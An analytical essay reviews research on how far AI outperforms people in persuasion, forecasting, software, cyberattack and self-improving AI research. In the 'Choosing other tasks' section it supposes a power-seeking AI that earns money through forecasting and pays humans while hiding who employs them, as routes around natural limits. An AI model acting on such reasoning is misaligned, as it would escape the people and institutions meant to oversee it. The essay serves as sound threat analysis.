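Early evidence favoured a low ceiling. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better only because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and a model that already does both has little left to gain.

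*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message the model had written. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

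Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added 1.59 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, a model trained with a hundred times the computing of the best models of 2025 would gain only about three points. But two versions of GPT-4o, dated August 2024 and March 2025 and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, a gain that would require about 160 times the computing if it came from size alone. The two versions differed in their later training, in which a developer adapts a model that has already learned to predict text.

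The researchers also trained models to persuade. At each turn a model produced at least twelve possible replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, selected the one most likely to change the person's mind. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised one small model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Overall, later training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. Instructing a model to provide facts and evidence raised it by 27 per cent, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Adapting the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points. Such adaptation might let a machine avoid the difficulty that very clever human leaders have with mixed audiences.

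Increasing model size therefore made models only slightly more persuasive. Cheap methods brought larger gains, and a small group could use them as easily as a large company. These methods worked largely by packing more factual claims into each conversation, but they also made the claims less accurate.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

To test whether AI had passed the human range of persuasive ability, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited skilled persuaders and offered the best of them prizes of up to £1,000. Fifty-six were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. Nineteen were professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Another 87 were the top performers in a persuasion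 tournament among 1,154 members of the public. Participants chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
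| Debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They scored 5 points higher than ordinary members of the public, and the AI scored 4.1 points higher than they did. The AI's lead over the best group was therefore nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst groups. An AI debating system described in 2021 could not match professional debaters, so machines took less than five years to surpass them, at least in text.

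The AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second, which would have taken more than eight and a half minutes at the debaters' pace. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 55 words and delayed them by 92 seconds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across all the human and machine groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell which ones were.

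Per word, then, the AI was no more persuasive than the best people. This is still awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who grant that people are slow but argue that speed is irrelevant in most areas. They can fairly answer that they meant teams with tools. The experiment stopped human persuaders from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, and a team with prepared answers might have closed some of the gap.

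Writing faster would soon stop helping an AI, because people have to read what it writes. Six replies of 294 words total about 1,760 words, which take seven minutes to read at 250 words a minute. That is already half the length of a typical conversation, so the AI could perhaps double its output before its readers ran out of time. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, and the data fit a logarithmic curve, on which doubling the claims again would add between two and three points.

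### From opinions to acts

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could change what people do, not just how they answer a survey. The models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

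But the researchers found no reliable correlation between how much an approach changed opinions and how many signatures it won. Giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with it. A machine that can change an opponent's mind may therefore still fail to get that person to act.

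In their contest between AI and experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations by giving each participant a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21p. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased it by 7p.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to evidence of this kind. In an earlier test, AI had talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, and they pointed out that people often donate of their own accord. Giving away part of £1, or signing a petition one already likes, is even further from acting against one's own interest. Their exact prediction about persuasion therefore still stands, but mainly because these experiments did not test it, and no ethics committee would readily approve one in which AI talked people into serious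 harm. Their reason for the prediction now looks much weaker, since trained people were clearly not near the limit at changing opinions or raising small donations.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. If a campaign got a tenth of all voters to sit through such a conversation, average opinion would differ by only about 0.2 points ten months later. This is reassuring about elections, but less so about acts that are hard to undo, such as giving away a password.

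### Contests with superforecasters

Forecasting is easier to test than persuasion because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

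ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led every model with a score of 0.081 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The best models had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026.

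AI systems matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events and require more judgment than questions about economic or other data series. Overall, the superforecasters were still narrowly first. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gives their score as 69.3 on a newer index. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this index is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

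Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has disputed the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, and AI systems now answer different ones, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in very little time. A superforecaster quoted in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted that if enough systems enter, one will pass by chance. With twenty systems that each had a 5 per cent chance, at least one would pass 64 per cent of the time. The human benchmark is also fragile because, as *The copier line* points out, half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from 57 market questions, each of which counts about nine times as much as one of their 521 data questions.

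A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids most of these problems by scoring a team of professional forecasters directly against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question, where zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 |
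| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.3 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. But four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind within a year. In de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he writes that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen, a company he works with, has an agent that read election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. He now thinks judgment matters less than he once believed, because people often rely on it when a proper analysis would take too long. As in persuasion, much of the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can handle.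 He adds that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so their results in such contests may partly reflect its help.

Planning requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if one acted in a certain way and are harder to make than ordinary forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought it still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already bad, an opposition victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload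 a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

Forecasts about AI have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in September.

### Where more thought stops helping

Parity with the best people fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it is also what one would see for a while if machines were on their way past them. The difference depends on how much of the remaining error anyone could remove. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it q, the expected Brier score is

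p(1 - p) + (q - p)².

A perfect forecaster would reduce the second part, the forecaster's own error, to zero, but the first part would remain. For an event with a true probability of 60 per cent, a perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 of someone who always answers 50 per cent. If the true probability is 95 per cent, the perfect forecaster's expected score is below 0.05.

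Football seems to have a high floor of this kind. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four leading models on all 104 matches of the tournament. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92 per cent of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Their agreement does not prove that they had reached the limit, because models trained on similar text could share the same mistakes. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same tournament. Their accuracy depended on how unequal the teams were, and it collapsed in the closest knockout ties, although the models had the most information about those.

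The lowest achievable forecasting error may be smaller for elections and wars than for football matches, and nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' error of 0.081 is irreducible. If AI stays level with superforecasters for several years while it improves at everything else, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about forecasting. The post *AI is not normal technology* counts both of their predictions as falsified or soon to be, which is premature for the forecasting one.

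Some systems limit prediction even when nothing in them is random. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. If the first measurement is wrong by e, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches L, the forecast stays useful for log₂(L/e) days. Measuring ten times as accurately adds log₂10, or about 3.3 days, and an extra month would require measurements about a billion times as accurate. A cleverer mind could design better instruments, but each tenfold improvement in accuracy would add only 3.3 days. Thinking harder about the same measurements could correct mistakes in the weather model, but not recover details that nobody had measured.

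Someone who can intervene in a chaotic system needs much less foresight. A controller that measures and corrects the system every day only has to predict one day ahead. Similarly, a driver can stay on the road without knowing when each gust of wind will come. Chaos therefore limits long plans made in advance more than it limits control by constant adjustment, though the latter requires some power to intervene.

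### Choosing other tasks

Yudkowsky's side has a further reply, which would hold even if both predictions proved correct. Instead of relying on persuasion or forecasting, a mind that wants power could work on problems where there is more room to outperform the best people, as there turned out to be in mathematics. It could then use the results to get what it could not get by argument.

A small advantage in forecasting can bring large returns if the forecaster can use it repeatedly. Suppose a market puts an event at 50 per cent and its true probability is 55 per cent. Knowing the true probability improves the expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.2475. But someone who found a thousand such bets in succession, staked a tenth of their money on each at even odds and won 550 of them would multiply their money about 150 times.

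Something like this may already be happening. In Alexander (2026), *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a founder claims that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is weak evidence, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. The four models that Ding and colleagues tested returned between -18 and +10 per cent on World Cup bets. Such profits also depend on other people being wrong, so they should shrink as more traders get equally good AI.

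An AI could also get round the condition about self-interest by paying people, since people who work for pay are acting in their own interest. If it could earn money, it would not need exceptional powers of persuasion to get a great deal of human help. It might only need to hide who the employer was, or what the work was for. Banks, employers' checks and the police would all stand in its way, and greater intelligence would not automatically overcome them. But people would have to maintain these obstacles, unlike the natural limits that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

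## Software: writing it, attacking it and using it for AI research

Banks and employers' checks are examples of a wider limit on intelligence, since most plans also need things that thinking cannot supply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) what those things would be once intelligence was plentiful. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that was smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and worked ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He then considered the marginal returns to intelligence, as an economist would. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does not help when it is short of planes.

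Amodei listed five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time. Physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, laws and habits slow people down, and nothing travels faster than light. Intelligence can eventually get around some of these limits, for instance by replacing an animal experiment with a quicker test in a dish. He therefore rejected both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

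In biology, he thought that with many more talented researchers, major discoveries could come at least ten times as often. A small number of scientists make most of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and the discoveries often come years later than they could have. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, but took another 25 years to see its use. But in the 1980s nobody could tell CRISPR from the many bacterial curiosities that have never led to anything, which makes the delay weaker evidence than it looks.

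The effect of a bottleneck is easy to calculate. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them thinking and 10 waiting for a laboratory. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project takes 10 days. It runs ten times as fast, and no further gain in intelligence can shorten it unless the wait changes. An AI that merely thinks ten times as fast as a person already gets the project down to 19 days. In general, if a share p of the work goes s times as fast, the whole goes

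1/((1 - p) + p/s)

times as fast. Returns to faster thinking diminish quickly, but halving the wait doubles the maximum speed-up, from ten to twenty. An AI clever enough to redesign the experiment could therefore achieve much more than one that only thinks faster.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, found a related limit in a simulation of scientific search. An agent picks hypotheses to test from a pool in which a share r are productive. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of a productive choice is β + (1 - β)r. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time. The first agent therefore finds productive hypotheses about five times as fast as the second,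 and it can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare those hypotheses are.

That ceiling comes from Luuk's definition of intelligence, under which an agent in the simulation can do no better than always pick the best hypothesis on the list. No agent can write a better list or invent a quicker test. The simulation is more convincing about the delay caused by slow tests. When each test took a hundred times as long, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed nearly a hundred times as long to finish. Luuk accepts that such limits are weaker in purely digital work. A computer can test a program in seconds, and a company can send it to millions of people without building a factory, so software is one of the first places where steep returns to intelligence should appear.

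### Writing code and shipping it

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed, and gave them a year to do it. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal in the tenth month.

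AI may not account for all of the increase, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. Two other methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant. They argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice, which is plausible, but the range of estimates is still wide.

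The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues could not measure what the extra code accomplished.

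The company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Returns to that spending diminished sharply. The extra spending could still be well worth it, because $856 is a small fraction of a programmer's monthly pay.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each with a similar developer from a year earlier and estimated the combined effect of three generations of coding tools. The first completes a line as the developer types, the second edits code alongside the developer, and the third works alone on a task. In the table below, a commit is a small batch of saved changes.

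| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting all three tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The returns look enormous when measured in lines of code but modest when measured in releases, the finished versions that users can install. Releases are closer to what people want from software, but a release with ten new features counts the same as one that corrects a spelling mistake. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large app marketplaces. There were more new apps than before, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had not yet found them.

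Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to code being a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above one when more of one input can easily make up for a shortage of another, and below one when it cannot. The paper's estimate is 0.25. At that elasticity, if a stage of production depends equally on code and human effort, doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent.

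The human work is hard to skip for now. According to METR's *Notes*, people who maintain some well-known programs would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed automatic tests. But a better model could write code that needs less review, or review the code itself, as AI had begun to do at the company He and colleagues studied. An estimate based on the tools of 2022 to 2026 is therefore weak evidence of where the ceiling will be once AI can do the later stages well.

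### Attack and defence

Attackers can skip several of these stages because they don't need customers or approval for their code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

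This is a return to cheap labour more than to high ability, but it can still be large. Suppose an attack costs a criminal £100 in labour, succeeds against one organisation in a thousand and brings in £50,000 when it succeeds. The average attempt brings in £50, so the attack is not worth making. If AI cuts the cost to £10, the attack becomes worth making against every organisation, even though it is no cleverer.

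Claude's attack on HAWK is better evidence about high ability. HAWK was a method of producing digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers had proposed it as an American standard for signatures that quantum computers couldn't break, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

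Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work of an attack. If a scheme has 128 bits of strength, losing half of them cuts the work by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. The model found something important that specialists had missed, and the search cost less than many of them earn in a year. But a person helped, and we can't tell from this result how many other schemes would have survived the same search.

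Nobody had deployed HAWK when its designers withdrew it the next day. A criminal who found the same weakness after banks and governments had adopted HAWK could have done great harm, because replacing a standard takes years. The value of such a discovery to an attacker therefore depends on whether defenders make it first. When both sides have the same model, the attacker's return depends on any lead over the defenders and on targets they have neglected, as well as on the model's ability.

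Suppose an attacker finds five flaws at random in a large program. If defenders have already fixed half of all the flaws, the attacker has a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the five still works. The chance falls to 41 per cent if they have fixed 90 per cent of the flaws, and to 5 per cent if they have fixed 99 per cent. Nearly all the benefit comes from the second half of the defenders' work, so a slightly better model could help a thorough defender much more than a careless one. Attackers and defenders using the same model would also tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first.

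After a flaw is found, organisations must test and install the fix, and AI may not speed up those steps as much as it speeds up finding flaws. If attackers need forty days to exploit a newly announced flaw and most organisations install the fix within thirty, most are safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, most are exposed, even though defenders have the same AI.

Defenders can create bottlenecks too. In Luuk's simulation, the agent with a β of 0.9 finished a digital search 8.6 times as fast as the one with a β of 0.1. When a tenth of the steps also needed slow authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast. A clever attacker wastes little time on bad ideas, so compulsory waiting takes up a larger share of its total time. This helps only if the attacker can't bypass the authorisation, and attacks often aim to bypass it.

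### When research would speed itself up

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion needed evidence about AI design, and so far this evidence has come mainly from software. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A gives the same ability from half the computing. Let R be the amount of research effort. A common model of progress, with a constant left out, is

dA/dt = A^(1-b) R^c.

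The number b measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out, and c measures how much progress extra research effort adds. c is below one if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. As long as people do the research and b is positive, progress slows unless R keeps growing.

If AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much of it, then R is proportional to A and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1-b+c). Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(c-b), which rises over time only if c is greater than b. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b-c) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for two sets of numbers, with a first doubling of twelve months in both.

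| Doubling of A | b = 0.5, c = 1 | b = 1, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |

In the first case, any number of doublings would fit into 41 months. That cannot happen, so something the equation leaves out must eventually stop the process. In the second case, progress slows down even though AI has completely taken over its own development.

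Yudkowsky had argued that self-improvement would keep to a pace people could follow only if diminishing returns followed exactly the right law, which in this model is c = b. But the range of laws that would allow this is wider than he suggested, because a small difference between c and b takes a long time to matter. If c exceeds b by 0.05, then after ten doublings software is about a thousand times as efficient, but the doubling time has fallen only from 12 months to 8.5.

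Estimates of the two numbers fall on or above the line. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of c divided by b range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If c is 1 and the first doubling takes twelve months, the fifth would take 7.6 months at the low end of that range and 3.2 months at the high end. These estimates are based on limited data.

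Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the same ratio at about 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the effort behind it had both been roughly tripling every year. They also calculated how much a better model must help researchers for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing. This calculation does not assume that AI already does all the research. They measured models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They found that each point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

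They estimated the recent figure at about 9 per cent a point. In February 2025, AI gave engineers little measurable help. Models then gained 16 points, and staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9 per cent a point compounds to fourfold over 16 points, whereas 15 per cent would compound to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found about a twofold gain, or little more than 4 per cent a point, and METR (2026) urges a great deal of caution about both the fourfold and twofold figures.

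The average could still hide a recent increase. If the first eight points brought nothing and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the benefit per point is rising. They note that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

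### Experiments, people and data

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which does not grow just because researchers become cleverer. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) calculate that the effect depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, growth still accelerates when c exceeds b. If it is exactly one, c counts only in part. For example, with c at 1, b at 0.5 and computing given 60 per cent of the weight in research, c counts for 0.4, which is less than b, so growth does not accelerate. If the elasticity is below one, growth accelerates only if b is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because people could then have set off an explosion without AI.

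They estimated the elasticity from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which means thinking easily replaced experiments. It fell to about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, in which case extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

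Both could come from the same history. Suppose a laboratory's research computing grows a hundredfold while its staff doubles. Computing seems to have replaced people. But if the laboratory's largest model has also grown a hundredfold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before, and twice as many people share them.

The data cannot show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of what it spent on training. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The dispute is mainly about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If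 an AI could predict better than people how small results would carry over to large models, it would in effect be creating more experiments.

Work that only people can do may be another bottleneck, but its share of the total is not fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a model of research in which better AI shrinks that share and also does its own part more efficiently. If people must do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, but an AI that takes over half of that tenth raises the limit to twenty. The model leaves out shortages of computing, which are the other half of the objection.

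Data could run short too. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the methods and the public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Training became 12 times as efficient with better data and 3.7 times as efficient with better model designs. An AI that only invented better designs would have missed most of the improvement in those years, at least at this small scale. However, models can also help select and write data, so they may take over this task too.

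Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up some parts of training and not others. If two processes each use half the computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, training becomes only twice as efficient overall. The resulting spurt of progress would end unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

### Whether it has sped up yet

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own research, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

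But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements can be true. If b is 1 and c is 0.5, keeping progress steady takes four times the research effort for every doubling of A. AI could supply most of that extra effort, and be a major factor in every gain, without the growth rate rising. Still, a remark in an interview is weaker evidence of acceleration than an index that the laboratory had tracked over time.

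OpenAI's figures look more like an acceleration. In November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year and then by about 14 per cent a year.

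The steeper trend covers only a few months, and AI systems doing research are not the only possible cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president had described the model from the next attempt, around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it previously couldn't. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation.

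Other measures of AI progress had sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to models that reason at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People credited coding agents with Anthropic's speedup but not with OpenAI's, which happened when agents were still poor. If each company sped up only once, and by about the same amount, Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

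That explanation does not work for OpenAI's loss because, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to reason at length. gw's explanation does work, and it predicts something different from self-improvement. A backlog runs out, so OpenAI's loss should go back to falling at about its old pace once the company has used up its stored ideas and spare computing. If the cause is AI doing the research, loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster, and it should start to fall faster at other laboratories as AI takes over more of their research. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published that company's loss curve on December 4, so outsiders can begin to compare the two companies.
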